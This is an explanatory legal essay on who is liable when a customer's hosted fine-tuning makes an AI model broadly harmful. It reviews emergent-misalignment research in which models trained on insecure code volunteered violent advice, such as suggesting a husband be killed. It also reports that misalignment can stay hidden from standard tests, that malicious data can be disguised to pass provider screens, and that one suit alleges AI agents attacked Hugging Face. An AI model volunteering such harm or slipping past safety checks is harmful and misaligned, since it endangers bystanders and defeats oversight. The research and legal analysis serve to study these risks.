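# Who is liable when a customer's fine-tuning makes a hosted AI model broadly harmful

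## How hosted fine-tuning works and what an injured person must prove

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller dataset to change how the model behaves. A business might fine-tune a general chatbot to answer in its house style, or to write code in an unusual programming language. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research estimating that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

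Several companies sell fine-tuning as an online service. The customer sends training data to the provider, the company that hosts the model and runs the service. The provider trains the model on its own computers and stores the fine-tuned version there. The customer uses that version over the internet but never holds its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does.

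The provider and the customer together make the finished model, and neither has a full view of it. This matters because fine-tuning can change more than the customer intended. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. If such a model leads to someone's injury, it is unclear who should pay, and whether the provider should have checked the customer's data or tested the finished model.

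### A fine-tuning job from upload to monitoring

A fine-tuning job begins with the customer's data. For a chat model, each training example is a short conversation that ends in the reply the model should learn to give. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a guide to the service on its Foundry platform as of May 2026, sets a minimum of ten examples, suggests starting with 50 good ones and recommends hundreds or thousands for a serious result. The customer also picks a base model and training method from those the provider offers, and can adjust technical settings such as the number of passes through the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the example replies. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

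Next the provider checks the upload. Microsoft confirms that the file has the right format and encoding and is smaller than 512 MB. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a 2025 text on models of the GPT-4 generation, also describes an automatic scan for harmful material that can stop a job before training starts. Customers cannot change the thresholds Microsoft sets. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes an automated screening step too.

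Training runs on the provider's machines. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For example, a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of adjusting them all, the method can train two thin blocks, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and add their product to the original. That leaves 65,536 numbers to train, one for every 256 in the block. The numbers trained on the customer's data can be a tiny fraction of the finished model and still change its behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to say whose product the result is.

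While the job runs, the customer can watch a few graphs. In a supervised job, these graphs show how closely the model's output matches the example replies, so a run on faulty examples can look like a complete success.

After training, the provider tests the model. OpenAI scores it in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model for the same purpose. Both companies leave the rest to the customer. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use, and Microsoft's *AI on Azure* (October 2026) warns that fine-tuning does not remove the need for safety work on the application.

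The customer decides whether to deploy the fine-tuned model. On Foundry, ordinary users may train a model, but only someone with an owner's permissions may deploy it. For OpenAI's models, the customer can also turn on automatic deployment, which makes the model live once training succeeds, even if nobody at the customer has tried it. The model stays with the provider. For one of its hosted services, Microsoft states that the customer cannot download a fine-tuned model, has exclusive use of it and may delete it at any time. The customer builds the product around the model, including its standing instructions and warnings, and decides who may use it.

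The provider's and customer's control overlaps most during monitoring. Every question and answer passes through the provider's servers, so the provider has the technical means to filter traffic or switch a model off. The customer knows its users and hears their complaints. Providers also sell monitoring tools. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes software that finds recurring failures in records of live use and tests possible fixes, but the customer decides whether to ship them.

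Almost none of this applies once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy and retrain the model, and the developer can't screen the training data or shut the model off. Williams and colleagues note that developers are less likely to have oversight of changes to an open model. But they add that someone who holds the weights may be better equipped to find and fix the risks of a modification than someone who fine-tunes through a provider's interface. A hosted customer cannot look inside the model it has changed, so it depends more on the provider's tests.

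### Which services exist in December 2026

OpenAI did much to create this market and is now leaving it. It opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by April 2024, OpenAI reported, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. The closure timetable is in OpenAI's *Deprecations*:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could not start.
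- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not create new jobs.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers cannot create new jobs either.
- Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the base model underneath.

That last date has already arrived for some models. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. In August, the shutdown list did not include fine-tuned versions of the full-size GPT-4.1. The closure therefore reduces the problem at OpenAI but does not end it, because models from past jobs still answer questions and an injured person usually has a year or more after the injury to sue.

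Microsoft still offers fine-tuning, including for some of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 it announced that from April it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and that fine-tuned GPT-4o models would stop running on 31 March 2027. Its May list of models available for fine-tuning also included the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini, GPT-5 for selected customers, and open-weight models from Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. The provider may therefore not be the company that built the model, and an injured person may face a separate developer, host and customer.

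Microsoft is also letting customers do more of the training themselves. In November 2026 it opened a public preview of Programmed Training. Brady explains that the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft runs the processors. *Together Post-Training*, a November 2026 announcement from Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, describes a similar service for the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi and says the customer owns the resulting models. Together AI also sells conventional managed jobs. In 2025, Google offered hosted tuning for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, and Amazon offered it for several developers' models on Bedrock. On the newer services, the provider looks more like a landlord renting out a workshop than a manufacturer, and it will probably argue this if sued.

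### Negligence

Tort law governs when one person must compensate another for an injury, whether or not they have a contract. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it. The claimant must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. The two relevant kinds of claim here are negligence and liability for defective products.

To succeed in negligence, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. Physical injury plainly qualifies as damage, but duty, breach and causation are harder to prove.

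American courts generally hold that anyone whose own conduct creates a risk of physical harm has a duty to take reasonable care. They are much less willing to require one person to control another. A provider will therefore argue that the claimant wants it to police its customers, and the claimant will answer that the provider trained and ran the model itself.

Breach means falling short of what a reasonable person would have done. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden B is less than the probability of the harm P times the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose an extra safety test costs $500 per fine-tuning job and would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 million injury. P × L is $1,000, so skipping the test is careless. If the chance is one in a million, P × L is $10, and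 skipping it is reasonable. Courts seldom have real numbers for these terms, and nobody has a good estimate of P for fine-tuned models.

Causation has two parts. The claimant must first show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Ordinary models sometimes produce terrible answers too, so the claimant would want to put the same questions many times to both the base model and the fine-tuned one, and compare the answers. The defendants control what the claimant needs to do this. Microsoft's 2025 text states that its service logs only the outcome of its safety test (deployable or not). The customer can delete the fine-tuned model, and once the provider retires the base model, the comparison may be impossible. Parties must preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but that duty may arise too late. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm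 from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that the difficulty of proving a causal link may be one reason.

The second layer is proximate cause, which limits the consequences a person is legally responsible for. It depends largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected this kind of harm. If someone else's crime comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm, it can relieve the defendant of liability, but usually not when the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless.

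### Defective products and shared liability

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful. The claimant must prove that the product was defective instead of proving that the company was careless. American law recognises three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. A design defect affects every unit. The usual test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, though some states also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to warn buyers of a risk they could not be expected to see.

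A fine-tuned model fits the manufacturing-defect category badly, because the training process worked as intended on the data it received. An injured person might instead argue that the provider's service was defectively designed because it lacked adequate tests, or that the provider failed to warn about the broad effects of narrow training. In many states both claims depend on what was reasonable, even when they are brought under strict liability. Strict liability also applies to products and generally not to services, and courts disagree about whether software is a product or a service.

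If several parties are liable, the amount the claimant recovers depends on how the law divides the damages among them. Suppose the loss is $1 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the person who committed the violence, 30% to the customer and 10% to the provider. The first has no money and the second is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full $1 million from the provider, so a rich provider is worth suing even if its share of the fault is small. The provider may then seek contribution from the other two, but it is unlikely to recover much. Under several liability, the provider pays only $100,000 and the claimant goes without the rest. States differ, and some mix the two rules. In most cases of shared fault, California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but each defendant pays only its own share of the damages for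 pain and suffering.

### A software firm's assistant

A hypothetical case can test these rules. A software firm fine-tunes a hosted model on 6,000 coding examples. Many contain security flaws that could let an intruder into a database, but none mentions violence. The firm uses the new model to run an assistant that will discuss any topic. A user complains to the assistant about his neighbour, it urges him to attack the neighbour, and he does. The neighbour, who has never used the assistant or agreed to either company's terms, sues both the firm and the model's provider.

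The case has three versions, which differ only in the firm's state of mind:

- In the unaware version, the firm bought the examples from a reputable supplier and had no reason to suspect the flaws.
- In the careless version, a routine security scan would have found the flaws and the firm never ran one. Nor did it try the assistant on anything except code.
- In the malicious version, the firm chose flawed code because it wanted a harmful model.

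The unaware firm has a good defence to a negligence claim, so the neighbour would turn to the provider or to strict liability. The malicious firm has no defence, but it may lack the assets to pay damages, and the provider will argue that a customer's deliberate wrong breaks the chain of causation. The neighbour would reply that checks exist partly to guard against malicious customers.

The careless version is the hardest case. A firm that fails to scan its code can expect hacked software, but a beating is a very different kind of harm, so the neighbour may lose on proximate cause if the court considers only the failure to scan. The neighbour has a stronger argument in the second lapse, which was releasing a general assistant after testing it only on code. Anyone who does that can expect trouble in conversations about other subjects. Whether anyone could have expected this particular trouble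 depends on what was known about emergent misalignment at the time.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a case about harm from a customer's fine-tuned model. The suits in the news concern AI companies' own systems. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit wants OpenAI held liable for a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Neither suit involves a customer who supplied the training data, so neither is likely to settle how a court should divide the neighbour's loss.

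## The insecure-code experiments and what a provider could foresee

The software firm's assistant is fictional, but its training data resembles the data used in a real experiment. In February 2025, the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code had started praising Nazis and giving violent advice. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in January, gives the fullest account. Whether a provider should have foreseen the neighbour's injury depends on what this experiment and later ones established, and when.

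### Training on insecure code

The researchers trained GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers, as a hosted customer would. Each of their 6,000 examples paired an ordinary request for programming help with a reply that contained a security flaw and no explanation. They filtered out anything that mentioned security. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

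The researchers also asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, many times each, and had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. They discarded incoherent answers and counted any score below 30 as misaligned. Surprisingly, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. When a user wrote that she was fed up with her husband, the model suggested having him killed. It told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills. The rate of misaligned answers rose with capability, from close to zero in weaker models to about 50% in the later GPT-4.1.

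Comparison models helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative comparison kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either. The researchers hypothesize that the intention behind the replies matters, not just the code. If they are right, a provider that scanned only the code could not tell the harmful dataset from the fairly harmless one.

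Training a model on insecure code requested for a class can still cause misalignment that ordinary test questions don't reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on this data. When test questions were worded like the training requests and mentioned preparing a class, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none for questions in ordinary wording. The rate for GPT-4o with the class wording was only 0.3%.

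The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because they drew interesting answers. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, only two, both very large, became misaligned in each of two training runs. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, though a test about harm and safety is bound to pick up some of what such training teaches directly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data can make the effect appear or disappear.

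The experiments harmed no one, and Betley and colleagues concede that their questions may not predict how much harm a model does in practice. One referee raised a stronger objection in *Nature*'s published *Peer Review File*, that practitioners would be unlikely to fine-tune a production model on insecure code. The researchers agreed that the risk is low when customers curate their data carefully, which the firm in the careless version of the running example did not do.

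### How this differs from losing refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and by 2023 it was public knowledge that fine-tuning can weaken this training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a small number of deliberately harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Ordinary data also made the model less safe. The share of harmful test requests that drew an answer with the worst possible harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after training on a similar set called Dolly. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing.

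A model with emergent misalignment offers harm to people who didn't ask for it, whereas a model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful. Betley and colleagues found that these problems can occur separately. Their insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, and the models they had trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The difference matters to the neighbour because the assistant's user only complained about him. If the user had asked for help planning an attack, the 2023 findings would cover the case almost exactly. Because the user did not, the provider can say that before 2025 researchers had warned it about a different danger.

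The neighbour's expert would also have to distinguish the two. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, compares each fine-tuned model with its base model on eight kinds of misbehaviour, adds a matched model trained on benign data, and reports refusals separately. A single misalignment rate can combine faults the base model already had, bad behaviour copied directly from the training data, and the broad effect the neighbour needs to prove.

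Qi and colleagues asked who should be liable when a customer removes a developer's safety training, by accident or on purpose. They thought the fine-tuning might break the causal link to the developer, assuming that nobody could have used the original model for the harmful purpose. They also wrote that companies offering fine-tuning of closed models have far more control over the training and should adopt safeguards. In court, a provider would cite the argument about causation, and the neighbour would respond with the one about control and safeguards.

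### The cause, and whether anyone can predict or fix it

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then turned individual features up or down to see what the model did. Turning one of them up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They named this feature "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters.

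Their explanation is roughly that a model learns to imitate many sorts of character, including villains, during its original training on a huge amount of text. Deliberately bad code is the kind of thing a villain would write, so strengthening the villain character is an easy way for the model to fit the fine-tuning examples. That character then also shapes the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as those about husbands or boredom. Later work mostly fits this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced features linked to such characters in open-weight models to web documents about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that the fine-tuning also weakens some useful features, and that restoring them can realign a model.

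The toxic-persona feature might give a provider advance warning. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their ordinary tests still detected no misalignment. Misalignment showed up in those tests only once bad examples reached 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. By those figures, the firm's "many" flawed examples might be too few to cause visible misalignment.

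Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless chat. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. The share rose to 22.3% when its standing instructions required it to answer inside a code template. A software firm's assistant could easily have instructions like that.

Another limit is that language models wrote almost all the bad data in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues used human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So it would matter where the firm's supplier got its code.

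Prevention looks at least partly feasible. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill they were training. In open-weight models, they could usually avoid the misalignment by stopping training early, although Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a training method that directly holds back the features responsible for the misalignment.

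Repair is less certain. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in a misaligned GPT-4o to almost zero by training it on 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* attributes a similarly fast recovery largely to the length of the replies in the new data. Dubiński and colleagues trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples. It then looked fine on ordinary questions but misbehaved about ten times as often when the prompt resembled its old coding data, though still only 0.41% of the time. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it is unsettled whether repairs remove the problem or only suppress it.

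### What providers knew, and when

Courts judge carelessness by what the defendant knew, or should have known, when it acted. OpenAI knew of the risk by 18 June 2025, when it published *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language summary of its research that presents the work as a possible route to an early-warning system.

| Date | Event | What a provider could learn |
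|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Qi and colleagues publish | Customers' data, even harmless data, can weaken refusals |
| February 2025 | Betley and colleagues post their first paper | Narrow training can make a hosted model volunteer violent advice |
| June 2025 | OpenAI publishes its own research | Bad advice on health, law or car repair has the same effect |
| January 2026 | *Nature* publishes Betley and colleagues | The effect is stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o |
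| April 2026 | Dubiński and colleagues publish | A model can pass the usual tests and still be misaligned |
| May 2026 | Schreiber and Goldstein publish | A lower learning rate prevents much of the effect |

OpenAI is the most exposed provider because its own staff reproduced the effect, and American law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their duties. Wang and colleagues also described how the effect might arise in practice, either from faulty training data or from a malicious person using a developer's fine-tuning service with data that looks innocuous enough to get past the safeguards. The 2026 version of their paper is in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

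Other companies can't claim for long that they didn't know about the effect. Betley and colleagues told *Nature*'s referees in 2025 that researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published follow-up work too. A company that hosts other developers' models may not have done such research, but courts often expect a business to know what experts in its field know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries about its product. If a court treats a host the same way, the host should have known about the effect within months of the first paper.

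### Courts look at the kind of harm

In American law, harm is foreseeable if the defendant could have predicted its general kind, even if not the chain of events that caused it. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor put up a flimsy barrier around a street excavation. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed through the barrier. His car hit a worker, who was splattered with liquid enamel at 400°F. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against the contractor. A car breaking through and injuring a worker was the obvious danger of a weak barrier, even though nobody could have predicted the seizure or the enamel.

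The rule also protects defendants. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise the common law for judges, gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The child drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because the injury did not come from the risk that made his act careless, which was that the gun would go off.

Whether the harm was foreseeable therefore depends heavily on how the court describes it. The provider would say that one stranger beat another after a software firm trained a model on faulty database code, while the neighbour would say more generally that a chatbot gave dangerous advice and someone got hurt. No rule fixes the right level of detail. Since February 2025, though, the neighbour has been able to argue that the harm was foreseeable at almost any level, because one of the best-known examples in the research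 is a chatbot that responds to a complaint about a husband by suggesting murder. His case differs only in that the complaint was about a neighbour.

The provider has unusually good evidence that harm before that date was hard to foresee. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing, and that the experts found the result highly unexpected. The researchers write in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. It is hard to argue that a reasonable company should have foreseen what specialists did not.

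The neighbour can reply that one of *Nature*'s referees thought the result unsurprising, since earlier work had already found a single internal direction that controls refusals across all subjects. But that referee was writing after the discovery, and Betley and colleagues answered that refusals are a separate matter. The neighbour's better reply is that Qi and colleagues had shown by late 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training. Knowing this, a careful provider might have tested every finished model for all kinds of harmful answers, and might have caught this one by luck. This argument could persuade some judges, but on balance the provider should still win most cases about violent suggestions the model volunteered if both the training and the injury came before February 2025.

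Even if a provider could not have foreseen the harm when it trained a model in 2024, that defence may not protect it later, because it still runs the model for the customer. The neighbour can argue that each month of service is new conduct, which the court should judge by what the provider knew that month. The seller of a lawnmower has no comparable control after the sale.

After publication, the provider's best argument is that the effect is unreliable. A company that hosts small open-weight models can point out that insecure code consistently misaligned only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights. A host of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 cannot rely on that result, because researchers found the effect in those models. A harm can also be foreseeable without being likely. Its likelihood matters more to the next question, whether a reasonable provider would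 have paid for a precaution.

### When someone else does wrong in between

The firm that supplied the data and the user who carried out the attack both stand between the provider and the neighbour's injury. Lawyers call their acts intervening causes. An intervening cause that relieves the earlier defendant of liability is called a superseding cause.

A later person's ordinary carelessness seldom relieves the earlier party of liability, because carelessness is common and expected. The driver in *Derdiarian* was careless, and the contractor was still liable. Deliberate wrongdoing is a harder case. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railway's derailed tank car had spilled petrol into a street, and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he was lighting a cigar, but not if he meant to start the fire.

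Most modern courts would look beyond the man's motive and ask, as the Restatement of 1965 does, whether the risk of such an act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If it is, the act does not excuse the defendant. This largely defeats the argument that the user's attack excuses everyone else, because the main danger of an assistant that urges violence is that somebody will do what it urges. Whether the customer's wrongdoing excuses the provider is a closer question. Courts have split on a similar one, whether a machine's maker is liable when a factory owner predictably removes the guards.

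Under the more specific theory of negligent entrustment, a person can be liable for injuries if he supplies a dangerous thing to someone he knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it. The usual examples are lending a car to a drunk driver and selling a gun to a dangerous buyer. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's supreme court held that a store could be liable for selling a rifle to an intoxicated man who then shot his former girlfriend. Courts developed the rule for physical objects, and some might refuse to extend it to an online service. But a hosted model fits the idea of lending rather well, since the provider can withdraw access at any time.

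The difficulty is showing that the provider knew about the particular customer. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns, along with one survivor, sued the manufacturers, arguing that the industry knew some of its dealers were supplying the illegal market. New York's highest court found no duty, partly because the claimants had not shown which dealers were responsible. It left open a claim against a manufacturer that had reason to know a specific distributor was supplying traffickers.

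A provider can raise the same objection to the whole case against it, because it knows that some fine-tuning jobs go wrong but not which ones. The objection usually defeats a negligent entrustment claim unless the provider had a specific warning, such as a failed safety test, a run of complaints about one customer's assistant, or an earlier upload that the provider had blocked. A provider that keeps serving the model after such a warning looks much more like the store in *Kitchen*.

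The objection is weaker against an ordinary negligence claim. A dairy knows that some raw milk carries dangerous bacteria but can't tell which bottles, so it pasteurises all of them. The gun makers in *Hamilton* had also lost track of their products, whereas a hosting provider has every dataset and finished model on its own machines. A known general risk is a reason to check every fine-tuning job if a check catches enough bad models to justify its cost, but existing checks miss many of them.

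### The three versions of the firm

Nobody expects a small software company to follow research on emergent misalignment, so in the unaware version publication changes little for the firm unless the provider passed the warning on. It changes a lot for the provider, which before February 2025 could say it was as surprised as everybody else. From mid-2025, a provider that hosted GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 could foresee that faulty data from an innocent customer would produce violent advice. The firm's innocence does not help the provider, because an innocent act that the provider could expect is not a superseding cause. The neighbour would still have to prove that a reasonable check would have caught this model.

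The careless firm's lawyers would argue that the foreseeable risk of training on flawed code was hacking, not a beating. Before 2025 that was probably right. Today an expert would say that flawed training code also carries a risk of general misbehaviour, but the court would ask what a reasonable software firm knew, and the answer may depend on the provider's documentation. If the provider had warned customers plainly that flawed examples on one subject can corrupt answers on others, the firm would lose most of its excuse and the provider would look more careful. If the provider knew of the risk and did not mention it, the neighbour has a failure-to-warn claim against the provider, and the firm has a good argument for a smaller share of the fault. The firm's carelessness is unlikely to free the provider altogether, because the provider could foresee that some customers would skip tests.

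Before February 2025, nobody knew that training on insecure code could make a model broadly harmful, so the malicious firm could hardly have planned its scheme earlier. The publication that made the scheme possible also put providers on notice of the risk, so a provider facing such a firm will rarely be able to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It would rely on the reasoning in *Watson* instead. The neighbour would cite the 1965 Restatement and, if OpenAI is the provider, OpenAI's own 2025 paper, which names malicious customers as a risk. The neighbour has the better argument if the provider ran no meaningful checks. If the provider ran sensible checks and the firm disguised its data well enough to pass them, the provider was probably not careless, and the court would not need to decide the question of superseding cause.

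## The removed machine guards: when a buyer's alteration frees the manufacturer

If a customer's fine-tuning makes a model dangerous, the provider can argue that the model was safe until the customer changed it, which lawyers call the substantial modification defence. Makers of factory machines have used it for decades, usually after an employer disabled a guard and a worker was injured. States disagree about how far the defence goes, and the courts that developed it assumed that the manufacturer no longer had the machine after selling it.

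### The hole in the safety gate

The leading case for manufacturers is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), from New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. In 1965 Reed-Prentice sold a plastic-moulding machine to Plastic Jewel Parts. A metal gate with a Plexiglas window covered the moulds, and the machine would not run while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the gate made impossible, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the window. In 1971 Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks, somehow got his hand through the hole, and the moulds closed on it.

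Reed-Prentice knew what Plastic Jewel was doing, because its representatives had seen the same holes in Plastic Jewel's other machines. When Plastic Jewel's plant manager asked for a gate that would suit the work, Reed-Prentice refused to change its design and complained in a letter that its customer had "completely flaunted the safeties". According to the dissenting judge, controls that required both of the operator's hands would have cost $200, and a different gate would have cost $400 to $500, on a machine that sold for $28,000. The jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice.

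The court threw out the verdict by six votes to one. It held that a manufacturer is not liable, in negligence or strict liability, if someone substantially alters the product after it leaves the manufacturer's "possession and control" and the alteration causes the injury. The manufacturer must design a product that is safe when sold, but it does not have to make abuse impossible or track what buyers do to each machine after it is sold. Reed-Prentice was not liable even though it could foresee the hole, because Plastic Jewel had made a "willful choice" to bypass the guard for the sake of production.

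The same court narrowed the defence in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014). A farmer's post-hole digger had a plastic shield over its rotating shaft. The shield broke after repeatedly hitting the ground, and the farmer removed it without buying a $40 replacement. Later, a 16-year-old girl was helping her stepfather use the borrowed digger when the shaft caught her jacket and tore off her arm. The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million because the jury could find that the shield was badly designed from the start. One of the engineers admitted knowing that it could hit the ground, and the companies never tested whether it would survive this. The jury gave 30% of the fault to the farmer and 67% to the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger. The dissenting judge called this "soak-the-rich fact-finding", and a provider sued alongside a small software firm would probably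 raise the same objection.

### A duty to warn that survives the alteration

Luis Liriano was also 17, and a recent immigrant, when a meat grinder caught his hand in 1993, a week into his job at a supermarket. Hobart had made the grinder more than 30 years earlier with a guard held on by three rivets. The supermarket had removed the guard, and the machine carried no warning against using it without one, although Hobart had started putting such warnings on new grinders in 1962.

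*Robinson* ruled out a claim that the grinder was badly designed. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a claim for failure to warn could still succeed. A manufacturer can learn more easily than its buyers how people modify its products, and a warning costs little compared with building a machine that nobody can tamper with.

The state court left it to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, to apply this rule to the facts. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), Hobart argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. The judges answered that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the job, as a road sign can warn of a steep hill and also point to a detour. A worker who could see the danger might not know that the grinder came with a guard and that he could ask for it.

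Hobart also argued that Liriano had not shown that a warning would have prevented his injury. The court put the burden on Hobart to show that it would not have, reasoning that leaving out the warning was careless because doing so tends to cause this kind of injury. The jury had assigned 5% of the fault to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket, and in a partial retrial Liriano was found one-third responsible for his own injury. The court upheld the judgment.

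*Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999) is a critical article by a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M and another in private practice. They point out that Liriano could not read English, and that the grinder had once carried a label telling users to keep their fingers out, but the label was gone by the time of the accident. It is fair to doubt that a second label would have saved his hand.

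### Liability for foreseeable alterations

New Jersey law is harder on manufacturers. In *Soler v. Castmaster, Div. of HPM Corp* (1984), the manufacturer had sold a die-casting machine with no guard. The operator started each cycle by pressing a button. Manuel Soler's employer added a safety gate and a trip wire that restarted the machine whenever a finished casting fell out. Soler reached in to free a jammed casting, and the machine closed on his hand. The trial judge dismissed his case because the employer had turned it into a different machine.

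The New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for trial for two reasons. First, a manufacturer stays liable if a defect in the original design contributed to the accident, however much someone has changed the machine since. Second, a manufacturer is responsible for a dangerous alteration if it was foreseeable and the manufacturer could have prevented or reduced the danger. The second reason contradicts *Robinson*, under which foreseeability is irrelevant once a buyer has deliberately disabled a guard. But the court in *Soler* did not have to apply it to a removed guard, because the machine had no guard to remove.

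The American Law Institute's Third Restatement on products liability, published in 1998, is closer to New Jersey's approach and has no separate defence for alterations. Under a comment on its design rule, an alteration is evidence about whether the product was defective, what caused the injury and how to divide the fault. The main question is whether a reasonable alternative design or warning would have protected people from the alteration. A manufacturer need not guard against behaviour that is sufficiently unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid. Under this approach, the $200 hand controls would have been among Robinson's best evidence.

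### Fine-tuning as the alteration

Fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training is like cutting a hole in a machine's safety gate. In both cases a buyer changes a reasonably safe product to suit its own business, and the change hurts someone who had no say in it. A provider can therefore plausibly cite *Robinson* in its defense.

A hosted model never leaves the provider's possession, so a court that reads the rule literally might never consider what the customer changed. The provider could reply that control means control over the model's behaviour, which it gave up when it let the customer choose the training data. I expect courts to look at why the rule exists.

 

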